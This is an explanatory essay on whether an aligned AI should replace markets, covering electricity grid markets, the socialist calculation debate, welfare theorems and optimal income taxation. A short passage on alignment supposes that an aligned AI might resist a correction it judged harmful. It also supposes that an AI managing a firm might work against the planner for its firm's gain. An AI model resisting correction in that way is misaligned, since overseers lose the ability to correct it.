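# Should a powerful aligned AI replace markets or preserve them?

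## What it would mean to replace markets

Every economy has to determine what to produce, how to produce it and who gets it. Most countries leave much of this to markets, in which independent owners trade at prices they agree on. The main alternative is a planner, a single decision-maker that directs an economy's production and distribution. The planners of the twentieth century were ministries and boards, and the economists Ludwig von Mises and Friedrich Hayek argued that no such body could do as well as markets. Advances in AI have reopened the dispute, because an AI far more capable than any human institution might overcome the limits that made those planners fail.

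*Max* (Parson 2020), a thought experiment about an AI that runs an economy, separates two objections to planning from the older debate. The first, about competence, is that planners could not supply what people want as efficiently as markets do. The second, about liberty, is that a state cannot control production without encroaching on its citizens' freedom. A capable enough AI could in principle overturn the first objection, but the second, if it holds at all, holds whatever the technology.

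### Who gets the electricity

Electricity is a good first case because supply and use have to match from minute to minute, and a shortage forces a choice between users. ISO New England's *How Resources Are Selected and Prices Are Set* describes how the organization, which operates the region's grid, uses a market to make that choice. Owners of power plants tell it how many megawatts they want to sell and at what price. Software sorts these offers by price, and every five minutes the operator accepts as many as it needs to meet demand, starting with the cheapest. The offer from the plant that would supply the next bit of extra demand sets the price, and the owner of every plant that runs receives that price, whatever they asked for.

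Suppose three plants each offer 100 megawatts for an hour, at $20, $40 and $90 per megawatt-hour. If users want 150 megawatts, the cheapest plant runs fully, the next runs at half output, and both receive $40. If users want 250, all three plants run and the price is $90. If users want 320, the plants can supply only 300, so somebody has to use less. In New England, large users can offer to cut their consumption for a payment, just as plants offer to produce. A cold store whose freezers stay cold enough for an hour without power might do so for $100 per megawatt-hour, while a smelter might want $2,000. The operator can accept the cold store's offer and leave the smelter running without knowing anything about freezers or smelting.

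The price here confronts each user with an opportunity cost, the value of the best alternative given up when a resource is used. Buyers in New England can purchase power a day ahead and settle any difference at the price during the hour itself. ISO New England gives the example of a buyer who purchases 100 megawatts for an hour at $52 per megawatt-hour but uses only half. If the price has moved to $49 by then, the buyer gets $2,450 back for the unused half. The $2,600 paid for that half is spent either way, so the real cost of using it would have been the $2,450 forgone.

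A planner facing the same shortage has no such offers and must decide directly who goes without. Something close to this happened in 2026 at PJM, the largest grid operator in the United States, even though it runs markets. PJM's *Board Decisional Letter on Critical Issue Fast Path* (2026) reports that two successive auctions for future generating capacity had fallen well short of what was needed to supply its 67 million people reliably. The board expected large users, chiefly data centres, to add about 70 gigawatts of demand by 2038. It therefore proposed that new large users who did not bring enough supply of their own would lose power first, before PJM turned to its usual programmes for reducing demand. The US Department of Energy had already issued an emergency order in May that allowed PJM to cut off data centres with backup generators as a last resort before rolling blackouts, according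 to Utility Dive's *PJM gets emergency approval to curtail data centers, large loads* (2026).

PJM's rule sorts users by category. A data centre has its power cut first because it is new and has no supply of its own, however much the lost hour would cost it. The rule also reflects the board's stated view of fairness, that newcomers should not make supply less reliable for existing customers. PJM lacked some of the information the rule needs, so the board proposed a registry of large users that local distributors would have to fill in.

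A planner that wanted to cut the least valuable uses of electricity first, instead of whole categories, would need to know what each use is worth. Estimates exist, but they are rough. The consultancy Brattle produced some for Texas, where ERCOT operates the grid, in *Value of Lost Load Study for the ERCOT Region* (2024). It put the cost of a one-hour outage at $3,964 per undelivered megawatt-hour for homes, $22,721 for medium and large businesses, and $666,907 for small businesses. The last figure is so high partly because small businesses use little electricity, so their losses are divided by a small number. A planner that followed these averages would black out homes first, including those where somebody depends on a ventilator. The estimates also vary with the length of the outage, and for homes the cost per megawatt-hour falls to $1,091 when the power is off for 16 hours.

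The market is also flawed here, because what people offer to pay depends on their wealth as well as their needs, and the household with the ventilator may be poor. Averages and auctions are therefore both imperfect ways to find out whose use matters most. A planner that knew about the ventilator would do better than either.

On October 9, 2026, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission, which oversees wholesale electricity in the United States, rejected most of PJM's plan before PJM could apply it. *FERC rejects most of PJM's large load interconnection plan* (Howland, 2026) reports that the commission objected because the plan intruded on the authority of the states and might be discriminatory. In the ruling, quoted in SEJ's *FERC Nixes PJM Grid's Plan To Cut Power To Data Centers* (2026), the commissioners said that federal law leaves retail sales of electricity to the states. Better forecasts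 or faster computers would not have answered these objections, because they concern who may decide and equal treatment.

### Prices, decisions and ownership

"Replacing markets" could mean abolishing prices, taking decisions away from people and firms, or ending private ownership. Each can happen without the others, though people who argue about markets often treat them as a single change.

New England's electricity system already combines private ownership and prices with a good deal of central decision-making. Owners choose what to offer, and one operator then decides which plants run. Scientific American's *An Introduction to Electricity Markets* describes how an algorithm in this kind of system combines all the offers, solves one very large optimisation problem within the limits of the transmission lines, and produces a price for each point on the grid. The method came from planning.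 *Optimal Wholesale Pricing and Investment Generation* traces the design of modern wholesale markets to mid-twentieth-century work by economists and engineers on the best way to run and build power plants. A planner and a market operator might therefore run nearly the same program, but they would get their numbers from different places. PJM's reformed market used engineers' estimates of each plant's costs when it opened in 1997, and the regulator did not approve a market-based version until 1999. An owner making an offer has much more money at stake in getting it right than an engineer estimating somebody else's costs, because a plant that asks too much may not run.

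Prices can also exist without private ownership. Answering Mises, the Polish economist Oskar Lange proposed that a socialist planning board could set prices by trial and error. The board would raise the price of a good that ran short and lower the price of one that piled up unsold, while the managers of public firms chose how much to make at the announced price. Prices would still guide production, even though no one would privately own the factories or bargain over what they buy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that markets themselves can in principle exist under other forms of capital ownership, and points to the long debate over "market socialism".

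Many systems combine prices that traders agree on with prices that a board announces. In April 2026, the federal regulator extended both a cap and a floor on the price in PJM's auctions for generating capacity, according to Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Accepts PJM Capacity Market Price Collar Extension* (2026). Offers determine the price between those limits, and the regulator determines it at the limits.

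A privately owned company can operate without internal prices. Inside a large company, managers and increasingly algorithms send goods from one department to another by instruction. Parson calls such companies islands of planning, and adds that they plan for private goals, not society's. Electricity used to work this way in many countries, where regulated monopolies decided on investment and operation within their own hierarchies.

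That leaves decentralised decisions without prices. Suppose that in a long shortage every household receives ten free kilowatt-hours a day and may not sell them. Each household decides for itself whether to heat a room or cook a meal, so these decisions are fully decentralised. But a family away for the week cannot pass its share to a neighbour who badly needs it, and has no reason to notice that need. Without a price or some substitute for one, nothing leads a household to weigh its own uses of electricity against anyone else's.

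An argument for one of the three features therefore doesn't by itself support the other two. If prices carry useful information, that is a reason to have prices, but Lange's board would have them too. Private property may give people some independence from whoever runs the economy, which would be a reason to have it even if an AI could calculate perfect prices.

### What alignment does and does not cover

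An AI is aligned if it tries to do what the people it serves want or would endorse, though it can be mistaken about the facts or about what people want. An AI is corrigible if it lets people correct, retrain or shut it down and does not work against their efforts to do so. Alignment does not guarantee corrigibility, because an AI that sincerely tried to serve people might resist a correction it judged harmful to them. A corrigible AI might still pursue a bad plan until somebody noticed and stopped it.

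Value pluralism is the view that there are many genuine values with no single correct ranking. Two people may disagree about whose electricity should be cut because one of them is wrong about how cold the houses will get, and better information would settle that disagreement. But if value pluralism is true, they could agree on every fact and still disagree, one giving priority to warm homes and the other to jobs at the smelter, without either being mistaken. An AI could not then discover the correct order of cuts, however intelligent it was, because no correct order would exist.

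Aligning the AI also doesn't change the interests of the people and firms it deals with. Parson assumes that the managers of firms under an AI planner are not pure altruists, and that they could use whatever freedom they keep to cut quality, skim off supplies, mistreat workers or push costs onto outsiders, as long as they can conceal it. In a power shortage, a data centre operator who learns that the AI spares urgent work has a reason to describe the centre's work as urgent. PJM expected trouble of this general kind when it proposed to pay large users only for verified cuts in consumption. Parson observes that a separate AI managing a firm may cause the same difficulty, because it may try to enrich the firm or simply disagree with the planner about what is good for society.

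### Four roles for an AI

Parson considers an AI that sets quantities, one that sets prices and one that adjusts the prices a market produces. We can add a fourth that has no special authority and trades like everybody else. Each would handle the shortage differently.

| The AI's role | What it does in a power shortage | What people and firms still decide |
|---|---|---|
| Decides quantities | Assigns an output to every plant and an amount to every user | How to use what they receive |
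| Sets prices | Announces a price for each place and hour | How much to produce or buy at that price |
| Corrects or runs markets | Adds a charge or subsidy to the traded price, or operates the auction | What to offer, what to bid and with whom to deal |
| Takes part in markets | Bids for a household, or manages a plant for its owner | All of this, and whether to use the AI at all |

The usual reason to correct a market is an externality, a cost or benefit that falls on people outside a transaction. If a data centre runs diesel generators during a power shortage, its neighbours breathe the fumes, and neither the data centre nor its customers pay for the harm. An AI correcting this market would add the cost of the fumes to the price of the fuel and leave the rest to buyers and sellers.

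These roles can overlap. An AI that bids for one household among millions changes little. But if a single AI managed most of the power plants and also did the buying for most households, there would hardly be two independent parties left to agree on a price. Under the definition of a market given above, that would effectively be planning, even though offers and prices would still appear on the screen. Some proposals try to prevent this by requiring AIs to compete. Cosmos Institute's *AI won't fix central planning* discusses one by Oliver Klingefjord and Joe Edelman, in which people would voluntarily join competing AI intermediaries that bargain with suppliers and pay them for the benefit they deliver.

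### Five assumptions

Cosmos Institute, which opposes AI planning, argues that defenders of planning assume a system that overcomes every objection, then challenge opponents to prove it impossible. It accepts that granting one or two premises can be useful but thinks each further one adds less. This complaint is fair and applies to the whole subject, but we can address it by granting the assumptions one at a time. If an argument for markets fails once we assume the AI has unlimited computing power, then it depended on limits to computing power; otherwise, it must rest on something else, and we can ask what.

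Five assumptions matter most.

- Unlimited computing. The AI can carry out any well-defined calculation at no cost. Parson grants this and declines to grant the data. Such an AI could compare every possible pattern of power cuts in an instant, but only by using figures for what each cut would cost, and the figures have to come from somewhere.
- Complete data. The AI has every fact that anybody has recorded or that an instrument could record. It would know the reading of every meter in the region. It might still not know how much a baker would give up to keep the ovens on for the next hour, unless the baker told it.
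- Truthful reports. People and firms answer the AI's questions honestly, even when a lie would pay. They still cannot report what they are unable to put into words, or the results of things that nobody has tried.
- Certain alignment. People know, and do not merely hope, that the AI tries to do what they want or would endorse. The AI could still make mistakes, so they might still want the power to overrule it.
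- Agreement on values. Everybody ranks the possible outcomes in the same way. Even an AI with unlimited computing, complete data, honest informants and certain alignment would need this, or some fair procedure in its place, before it could say whether the homes or the smelter should go dark first.

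## The debate over economic calculation

During the First World War, several European governments spent years directing factories, food and fuel by order. The Austrian philosopher and economist Otto Neurath thought a peacetime economy could work in much the same way. A central office would keep accounts and draw up several complete plans in physical units, such as tonnes of coal, hours of work and numbers of homes. People would then choose the plan whose overall results they preferred. Neurath concluded that a planned economy could do without money. He reasoned that an economy exists to meet needs, and that physical accounts show how far a plan meets them, while money shows only what goods will sell for and leaves out values that have no price.

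Mises (1920) started the long debate with *Economic Calculation in the Socialist Commonwealth*, a reply to Neurath. He thought Neurath had overlooked an insurmountable difficulty in deciding how to make things, not in deciding which things to make.

### Two ways to build a railway

Mises asked how a socialist government would decide whether to build a railway, and along which route. To use made-up figures, suppose a tunnel through a hill would take 3 million hours of labour and 20,000 tonnes of steel, while a longer line around the hill would carry the same traffic but take 2 million hours and 40,000 tonnes. Neurath's physical accounts would be enough to choose between them if one route needed less of everything. Since neither does, somebody has to judge whether a million hours of labour are worth more than 20,000 tonnes of steel.

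With labour at $20 an hour and steel at $800 a tonne, the tunnel costs $76 million and the longer line $72 million. If steel instead costs $1,250 a tonne, the tunnel costs $85 million and the longer line $90 million. The better route therefore depends on how much shipyards, bridge builders and other buyers would pay for the same steel, which the railway's engineers can't learn by studying the hill.

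Mises's argument runs as follows:

- To choose sensibly between methods that use different inputs, a planner has to compare the inputs in a common unit.
- Physical quantities provide no such unit. Hours of labour don't either, because they leave out scarce materials and ignore differences in skill.
- Money prices do provide one, but capital goods such as steel and machinery get prices only when independent owners trade them.
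- Under socialism the community owns all capital goods, so nobody trades them.
- A socialist planner therefore cannot compare methods of production, and cannot direct production rationally.

Mises's argument is narrower than the slogan that socialism is impossible. He accepted that citizens of a socialist state could trade consumer goods, such as beer for cinema tickets, and use money to do so. He allowed that planners might know exactly which goods people most urgently needed. He also granted that an unchanging economy could, in theory, keep using methods inherited from a market. So an aligned AI that knew what everybody wanted would still face the calculation problem Mises described, as long as the economy kept changing.

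Mises conceded that planners might value an input by working out which needs would go unmet without it, but denied that they could turn such values into a money price. This step in his argument looks weak, because planners don't seem to need a money price. If losing a tonne of steel would hurt people as much as losing 55 hours of labour, then a tonne is worth 55 hours, and the tunnel is the better route. The Soviet mathematician Leonid Kantorovich later showed how to calculate such valuations, now called shadow prices, from physical data and a goal. The remaining doubt is whether anybody could trace the effects of each input through a whole economy. Mises thought that the mind of one man, "be it ever so cunning", was too weak for this, which may be true of people but not of an AI.

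### Barone's equations

The Italian economist Enrico Barone studied the planner's task in a 1908 essay, twelve years before Mises. Hayek later reprinted it in *Collectivist Economic Planning* (Pierson, Mises and colleagues, 1935). Barone imagined a ministry that ran production with publicly owned land and capital, gave every citizen a share of the income from them, and let people spend or save as they liked. The economy would have no money, only ratios at which people could exchange one thing for another. Barone asked which ratios and quantities would give the greatest collective welfare, by which he meant a position where the winners from any change would gain too little to fully compensate the losers.

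Leaving out saving and new capital, the ministry's equations are of three kinds. One kind concerns physical limits, and there is an equation for each resource:

steel available = steel people use directly + (steel per bridge × bridges) + (steel per ship × ships) + …

Another kind sets the value of each product equal to its cost:

value of a bridge = (steel per bridge × value of steel) + (labour per bridge × value of labour) + …

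The remaining equations describe how much of each thing people would choose at any given set of ratios. Barone showed that there are as many independent equations as unknowns, and that the same equations describe free competition. So a ministry that wanted the best result would bring back prices, wages, interest, rent and profit under other names.

Both sides used this result. Huerta de Soto (2014), in *The Unjustified Shift in the Debate Toward Statics*, points out that economists first drew the parallel with markets to refute socialists, who had promised something quite different. Socialists then argued that if the equations were the same, a planner needed only a practical way to solve them.

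Barone didn't think the ministry could solve the equations on paper. If production methods were fixed and known, such as how much steel and labour a bridge takes, the calculation would be huge but possible. But he found it "frankly inconceivable" that the ministry could work out the cheapest methods in advance. Finding them would take experiments on a very large scale, because a new method is often economical only at a size nobody has tried, and some of the experiments would fail. Barone therefore rejected the hope that planning would avoid the waste of failed firms. An AI could replace some of these experiments with simulations, but it would have to run the rest, as Barone expected his ministry to do.

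### A board that posts prices

In the 1930s Lange and the economist Abba Lerner defended Lange's price-setting board as a way round the calculation. Their argument has roughly this form:

- A manager who compares methods needs to know the terms on which each input is available. It makes no difference whether owners bargained over those terms or a board announced them.
- Managers who take the announced prices as given, and follow the right rules, will choose as firms would under perfect competition.
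- The board can see shortages and surpluses, and can correct its prices accordingly.
- A board can therefore find usable prices for capital goods without private owners.

Friedman's *Ronald Coase, Abba Lerner, and the Calculation Controversy* describes the rest of the procedure. Households choose their jobs and purchases freely, while managers follow two rules. They must use the combination of inputs with the lowest average cost, and they must expand output until the marginal cost, the cost of one more unit, equals the price. Beyond that point, an extra tonne of steel would use up resources worth more than the steel.

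Suppose ten public steelworks can each make their first tonne for $500, and the marginal cost at each rises by $30 with every thousand tonnes. The board starts by posting a price of $800. Each steelworks then stops at 10,000 tonnes, where one more tonne would cost $800. The railway's manager, following the cost rule, picks the longer line and orders 40,000 tonnes. Other users order 240,000, so orders exceed output by 180,000 tonnes.

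The board raises the price to $1,250. Now each steelworks makes 25,000 tonnes, the railway's manager switches to the tunnel, and other users cut back. This time 80,000 tonnes are left over, so the board lowers the price to $1,100, and output matches orders.

| Price per tonne | Tonnes produced | Tonnes for the railway | Tonnes for other users | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $800 | 100,000 | 40,000 | 240,000 | 180,000 short |
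| $1,250 | 250,000 | 20,000 | 150,000 | 80,000 left over |
| $1,100 | 200,000 | 20,000 | 180,000 | Balanced |

The board didn't need to know about the hill or any steelworks' costs to lead the railway's manager to choose the tunnel. This seems a good answer to Mises's claim that only owners can produce prices, when the good is a standard one that many people order repeatedly. It works less well for a turbine designed for one dam, because nobody keeps a stock of such turbines and the board would have no shortage or surplus to observe.

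The adjustment also takes place in the real economy, so if builders had started on the longer line while steel was at $800, the correction would have come too late for them. According to the economist Jacek Kochanowicz's introduction to the 1990 edition of Mises's essay, Hayek also asked what would motivate managers and prevent them from cheating, and expected that an army of controllers would have to check their calculations. A capable AI could do the checking with few resources, but it could tell that a steelworks had missed a cheaper method only if it knew of that method itself.

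### Hayek's objection and Lange's computer

Hayek's best-known contribution, *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), is about where the numbers in the equations come from. To calculate the best plan, a planner must know what resources exist, what people can make with them and what people want. Hayek argues that no single mind ever has all these facts. Each person knows some of them, often local and short-lived, and some that are hard to put into words. *Cybersocialism and the Future of the Socialist Calculation Debate* (Dapprich and Greenwood, 2024) cites two of Hayek's examples, a shipper who decides on the spot how to move goods and a trader who lives off local differences in prices. If Hayek is right, no planner can find the best plan by calculation alone, however fast.

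Lange gave his last answer in *The Computer and the Market* (1967). He recalled that Hayek and the British economist Lionel Robbins had thought it impossible in practice to solve thousands of simultaneous equations, and wrote that his reply would now be "so what's the trouble?" A computer, he said, could solve them in less than a second. He called the market, with its slow rounds of adjustment, "a computing device of the preelectronic age".

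Lange's computer deals with the number of equations, which Barone had thought surmountable. It doesn't deal with Barone's unknown recipes or Hayek's scattered facts, because somebody has to find the numbers before the computer can start. Hayek's objection is stronger against Lange's computer than against his earlier board. In the steel example, the facts stayed with the managers and the board needed only the totals of orders and output, but a computer that replaced the whole procedure would need the facts themselves.

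Lange's essay is more cautious than its famous line. He admitted that some economies might be too complex for any computer, and that he had simply assumed the board's adjustments would converge. He also wanted the computer's forecasts to be confirmed in the actual market for consumer goods.

### Whether the two sides meant the same problem

For decades many economists thought Lange had won. *The Socialist Calculation Debate* (Boettke, Candela and Truitt, 2024) quotes the American economist Robert Heilbroner, who remembered that view from his student days in the 1930s. In 1990 he said that Mises had been right, and pointed to the Soviet Union, whose pricing had grossly misallocated effort. That is direct evidence against the Soviet system but only indirect evidence against Lange's board. Kochanowicz writes that the communist economies coordinated production by command and bureaucratic allocation,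 not by prices that rose with every shortage.

The American economist Don Lavoie gave a different reason for reopening the debate in *Rivalry and Central Planning* (1985). He argued that the two sides had talked past each other because they meant different things by "the problem". Lange and Lerner meant how to work out the right prices from known resources, methods and wants, while Mises and Hayek meant how anybody comes to know these things as they keep changing. If he was right, even a perfect solution to Lange and Lerner's problem could leave Mises and Hayek's unsolved.

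Mises wrote in 1920 that an economy without change could dispense with economic calculation, so a method that works only in such an economy does not answer his objection. Lange said in 1967 that his essay of the 1930s had considered only static equilibrium, in which all the data stay the same.

But the misunderstanding was only partial. Mises had also claimed that a coal syndicate and an iron syndicate under common ownership could never form a price between them, and Lange's board is a direct reply to that claim. Not every socialist thought only about a static economy, either. In *Statics and Dynamics in Socialist Economics* (1937), Lerner warned fellow socialists that models of competitive equilibrium misled them because the models were static, and preferred to start from marginal opportunity cost. But Lerner was still more concerned with the rule managers should apply than with how they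 would discover their alternatives.

Hayek was also partly responsible for the confusion. In his introduction to the 1935 collection that included work by Pierson and colleagues, he described the economic problem as dividing resources between competing purposes. If training one doctor costs as much as training three teachers, a society may prefer the three teachers even though it needs another doctor more than another teacher. A reader could easily take this for a problem that enough data and arithmetic would solve.

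Lange thought markets handled change badly. He argued that present prices reflect present conditions, but a large investment changes those conditions, as when a new television industry creates the demand for television sets. He therefore wanted to plan long-term investment using calculated future prices instead of leaving it to the market. So Mises and Lange disagreed about change, at least by 1967, and Lavoie's reading makes their disagreement look more like a misunderstanding than it was.

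### The argument applied to AI

Boettke and Candela (2023), in *On the feasibility of technosocialism*, apply Lavoie's reading to AI. They take the word "technosocialism" from Brett King and Richard Petty, who use it for a society in which AI automates production and brings abundance and equality. Boettke and Candela regard this as Lange's mistake repeated with better machines. Their case comes down to three claims:

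- Planners need to know which of the many technically possible methods are worth using.
- That knowledge depends on context, and emerges only when people exchange property rights.
- AI improves the processing of data, which is a different thing from exchange.

They conclude from these claims that no advance in computing can replace the market. This conclusion depends on the claim that the knowledge can be obtained only through exchange.

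Dapprich and Greenwood, who think planning may be feasible, say that optimisation can instead start with a large set of possible methods and pick out the economical ones. Given both railway routes, and enough information about other uses of labour and steel, it would choose the tunnel, though somebody would still have to think of the tunnel first. The resulting shadow prices could then guide local managers much as market prices do, letting them use what they know without having to report it. This restores Lange's division of labour, with a computer in place of the board's trial and error. Dapprich and Greenwood admit that existing models plan whole sectors, not individual firms, and that they do not show what would lead people to look for better methods.

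Knowledge Problem's *AI and Economic Calculation* quotes Steven Phelan, who argues that a machine makes a poor entrepreneur because no outcome matters to it until people tell it which outcomes should matter. This argument is weaker if the AI is aligned, but the AI would still have to find out how much of one thing people would give up for another.

Dapprich and Greenwood also reject the claim, made by the economists Peter Boettke and Peter Leeson in 2005, that Mises demonstrated socialism to be impossible. They argue that reasoning alone cannot settle whether socialism is feasible, because that depends on facts that may change, such as the speed of computers and the design of institutions. They also note that the objection has shifted. Mises assumed that planners already knew which consumer goods to aim for and asked how they would produce them, while recent critics ask how planners would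 keep discovering what consumers want. This complaint comes close to calling the thesis unfalsifiable, because no result could count against it if every improvement in planning prompts a new version of the objection. Dapprich and Greenwood reply to the recent critics that several planning models already let people buy consumer goods with tokens. The planners raise the token price of anything that runs short, and then increase production of goods whose price exceeds their cost.

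Whether the charge is fair depends on what it means to say that the knowledge emerges only through exchange. If economic knowledge is defined as whatever exchange reveals, then no planner can have it, but that doesn't show that people would be worse off under one. If the claim is that people don't work out what a tonne of steel is worth to them until they have to pay for it with their own money, it could be false. An AI might ask good enough questions to find out, or predict the answers from what people do.

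Mises argued that publicly owned firms succeeded because they were oases in a market economy and could copy its prices and improvements. An AI planner that took over today would likewise inherit a full set of market prices, and might do well for years by making small changes to them. A convincing test of whether it could plan without markets would therefore have to last until technology and tastes had changed so much that the old prices were no longer useful.

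## What an aligned planner could do better than markets

An AI that could plan for decades without market prices to copy would answer Mises's argument that rational planning is impossible without them. People would still need a reason to prefer it to markets. The best one is that markets fail in ways economists have long understood, and a planner that knew enough could avoid those failures and aim directly at people's welfare.

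### The case for replacement

Owners with market power can gain by supplying less. Suppose one company owns the two cheaper of the three power plants described earlier, which can each supply 100 megawatts, at $20, $40 and $90 per megawatt-hour. If users want 150 megawatts and the company offers both plants at cost, the price is $40 and the company makes a profit of $2,000 an hour. If it falsely reports that the $40 plant has broken down, the $90 plant has to run, the price rises to $90, and the company's profit rises to $7,000 an hour. Users pay more than twice as much, and the region spends an extra $2,500 an hour to generate the same electricity. A planner that ran all three plants for the public would have no reason to do this.

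Market prices also leave out externalities, such as the fumes from a data centre's diesel generators. *Liberalism Forever* (Goldstein and Salib, 2026) defends markets but counts externalities among their main failures. Scientific discoveries are an extreme case, because anyone can use a discovery without using it up, and almost all the benefit goes to people who never paid for it. A patent rewards an inventor by letting them charge for something that costs nothing to share, whereas a planner could fund the research and give the results away. Goldstein and Salib add that asset prices reflect the preferences of people alive now, who usually care little about the distant future. A planner could also take the interests of future people into account.

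Even a market with none of these faults gives more weight to the wants of people with more money. Suppose there is enough power one evening to heat either a home or a swimming pool. The family in the home spends $10,000 a year and would pay up to $5 for the heat, while the pool's owners spend $100,000 a year and would pay up to $20. The market heats the pool. But economists often assume that an extra dollar matters ten times as much to someone who spends a tenth as much. If so, a cold evening hurts the family as much as losing $50 would hurt the pool's owners, and a planner that aimed at welfare would heat the home.

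People also sometimes want things that are bad for them. Hammond (1997), in *The Efficiency Theorems and Market Failure*, points out that most governments ban some drugs and make children go to school because they do not always trust people's choices to reflect what is good for them. An aligned AI might act on what people would endorse on reflection, but this is an improvement only if it judges what is good for them better than they do.

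A planner can combine all these concerns in a social welfare function, a rule that ranks outcomes for society as a whole based on how good they are for its members. No firm in a market has this kind of goal. The simplest such function adds up everyone's well-being, which assumes that well-being can be measured on one scale.

### What the welfare theorems prove

The standard defence of markets rests on two theorems that the economists Kenneth Arrow and Gérard Debreu put into their modern form in the 1950s. Both relate competitive equilibrium to Pareto efficiency. In a competitive equilibrium, everyone makes the choices they like best at the going prices, and supply matches demand for every good. An allocation is Pareto efficient if nobody can be made better off without making someone else worse off.

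Under the first theorem, every competitive equilibrium is Pareto efficient, given these conditions:

- No buyer or seller is large enough to influence prices.
- Everything people care about has a market. Goods count as different if they differ in date, place or circumstances, so electricity in Boston on a windless evening ten years from now needs its own price today.
- There are no externalities outside those markets.
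- Some small change in what a person has would always make that person better off.

The proof starts by supposing that a different allocation makes one person better off and nobody worse off. That person's new goods must cost more than they could afford, or they would have bought them already. Everybody else's new goods must cost at least as much as their old ones, because otherwise they could have bought something better with the money left over. So at market prices, the new allocation costs more in total than everything in the economy is worth. But firms are already producing the most valuable output they can at those prices, so the economy can't supply the new allocation.

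Under the second theorem, competitive markets can reach almost any Pareto efficient allocation if a government first redistributes wealth in the right way. It must use lump-sum transfers, which are taxes and payments that don't depend on anything people do. This theorem needs stronger conditions than the first, including that there are no economies of scale. For example, a railway tunnel might cost $76 million to dig, while letting one more train through costs almost nothing. Under perfect competition the toll would fall to almost nothing, so no private owner would dig the tunnel, even if it was worth far more than $76 million to passengers. Blaug's *The Fundamental Theorems of Modern Welfare Economics, Historically Contemplated* lists economies of scale among the exceptions to the first theorem too, along with public goods and imperfect information. Economies of scale don't break the first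 theorem's proof, but they may mean that there is no competitive equilibrium for it to describe.

Hammond adds that the same distribution of wealth may lead to several equilibria, some much worse than the one the government wanted. Efficiency is also a weak standard. In Hammond's example, a dictator consumes everything except the minimum that keeps a group of slaves alive, and this is Pareto efficient if nobody can help the slaves without taking something from the dictator.

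### A perfect planner against a perfect market

Goldstein and Salib use the theorems to argue against planning. They imagine a world where inventors have run out of new ideas, the problem of gathering information is solved, and a superintelligent planner wants only to maximise social welfare. Even this planner, they argue, "could not, even in principle, produce a better outcome" than markets.

The outcome the planner most prefers must be Pareto efficient, because otherwise it could improve on that outcome by helping somebody without harming anyone. By the second welfare theorem, markets would reach the same outcome from some distribution of wealth, and lump-sum transfers can create any distribution. The planner could then improve on markets only by costing less to run, and Goldstein and Salib expect that AI would have made trading very cheap too.

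If the conditions of the second welfare theorem hold, the argument is sound, but it shows only that planning and markets can do equally well. Arnsperger and De Villé (2002), in *Could homo œconomicus become a revolutionary?*, point out that the theorem could equally support a fully planned society. A planner powerful enough to make the right transfers could hand out the final goods directly, without trading. Socialists had made similar use of Barone's equations.

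Goldstein and Salib also rightly warn that we can't base policy on the assumption of a perfect AI, but we can't assume a perfect market either.

### When the conditions fail

The theorems apply only to markets without the failures that make planning attractive. They rule out companies large enough to influence prices, such as one that gains by shutting a power plant, and externalities such as diesel fumes. A perfect planner would tie with a perfect market, but that doesn't show how the planner would compare with a market that has these failures.

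Goldstein and Salib accept that market failure is the crucial question. They answer that governments can break up monopolies and tax pollution, and that AI will make it easier to measure harms and bargain over them. If they are right, market failures justify correcting markets but not replacing them.

Their historical evidence about market power is ambiguous, though. They say Standard Oil and U.S. Steel had enormous early advantages but do not dominate their industries today. They credit trade and the invention of substitutes. But they also say the US government broke up Standard Oil, so that case can't show that market forces would have been enough to end its dominance.

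Pollution can also make the second theorem fail, even if people can buy and sell the right to pollute. Hammond reports a 1972 result by the economist David Starrett that harmful externalities violate one of the theorem's conditions. For example, smoke from a factory hurts a nearby laundry until the laundry closes, and after that more smoke does it no harm. There may then be two stable outcomes, clean air with a laundry and smoky air without one. Prices that reflect the damage from a little more smoke could keep the town in the worse outcome, whereas a planner could compare the two outcomes as a whole.

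The economist Joseph Stiglitz challenged the theorems' assumptions about information. According to Roemer's *An Anti-Hayekian Manifesto*, he argued that uncertainty undermines both theorems as well as Lange and Lerner's price-setting board, which relied on the same picture of markets. In 1986 Stiglitz and Bruce Greenwald showed that when information is imperfect, a government that knows no more than private traders can usually find some change that makes everybody better off. For instance, insurers can't see how much their customers drink before driving, so careful drivers pay for the accidents of others. A tax on alcohol could reduce accidents, and therefore premiums, enough to leave even drinkers better off. This result is a serious problem for the view that only a planner with superior knowledge could improve on markets, though taxing alcohol is a much smaller task than running the economy.

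### How much the transfers do

Goldstein and Salib's argument also depends heavily on redistribution, as a public exchange in January 2026 showed. *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?* (MacAskill, 2026) had argued that society should aim for "viatopia", an intermediate state from which it could steer towards a very good future, instead of accepting whatever markets and geopolitics produce. A commenter called Simon replied that, by the welfare theorems, markets without failures would maximise social welfare. The philosopher Toby Ord called this a common misconception. He wrote that billions of people could still live in poverty under the first theorem, and that under the second "it is often the transfer that is doing most of the work". Simon agreed that the original comment had not explained why redistribution matters.

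A small example shows how much more redistribution can help a poor person than trade does. Arnsperger and De Villé describe two people in an economy with two goods, say bread and fuel. One starts with 5.5 units of bread and 3.5 of fuel, and the other with half a unit of each. Suppose both have the same tastes and always spend half their income on each good. After trading, the poorer person has about 0.63 units of bread and 0.42 of fuel, which is hardly better than before. If a government had first split everything equally, that person would have had 3 units of bread and 2 of fuel, and because their tastes are identical, neither person would have had a reason to trade.

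Arnsperger and De Villé quote the economist Amartya Sen, who said that the second theorem belongs in a "revolutionary's handbook" because reaching a fair outcome this way might require a total reallocation of ownership. An AI planner would need comparable power to redistribute, so it would face the same political obstacle. But Sen's point does mean that nobody can use the theorem to defend markets with roughly the present distribution of wealth.

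### Taxing ability that nobody can see

Lump-sum transfers also need a lot of information. A government could easily pay everyone the same amount, but the best transfers differ from person to person because some people can earn much more than others. *New Perspectives on Public Finance* (Stiglitz 2002) describes lump-sum taxes as efficient if the government has all the information about each individual. In practice, the government can observe what people earn, which depends on both their ability and how much they choose to work.

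In *An Exploration in the Theory of Optimum Income Taxation*, Mirrlees (1971) worked out what follows from this. A simplified version of his model has two bakers. The faster one could bake 30 loaves in a full day and the slower one 10. Each baker's well-being is the number of loaves they eat multiplied by the share of the day they have free. The government wants to maximise the product of the two bakers' well-being, which favours equality.

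Without taxes, a faster baker who works a share *y* of the day has a well-being of 30*y* × (1 − *y*), which is highest when *y* is one half. The slower baker also works half the day. If the government takes ten loaves from the faster baker, however many that baker makes, and gives them to the slower one, the faster baker's well-being becomes (30*y* − 10) × (1 − *y*), which is highest when *y* is two thirds. The slower baker stops working. The last row of the table shows what happens if the government instead takes half of everything each baker makes and shares the proceeds equally.

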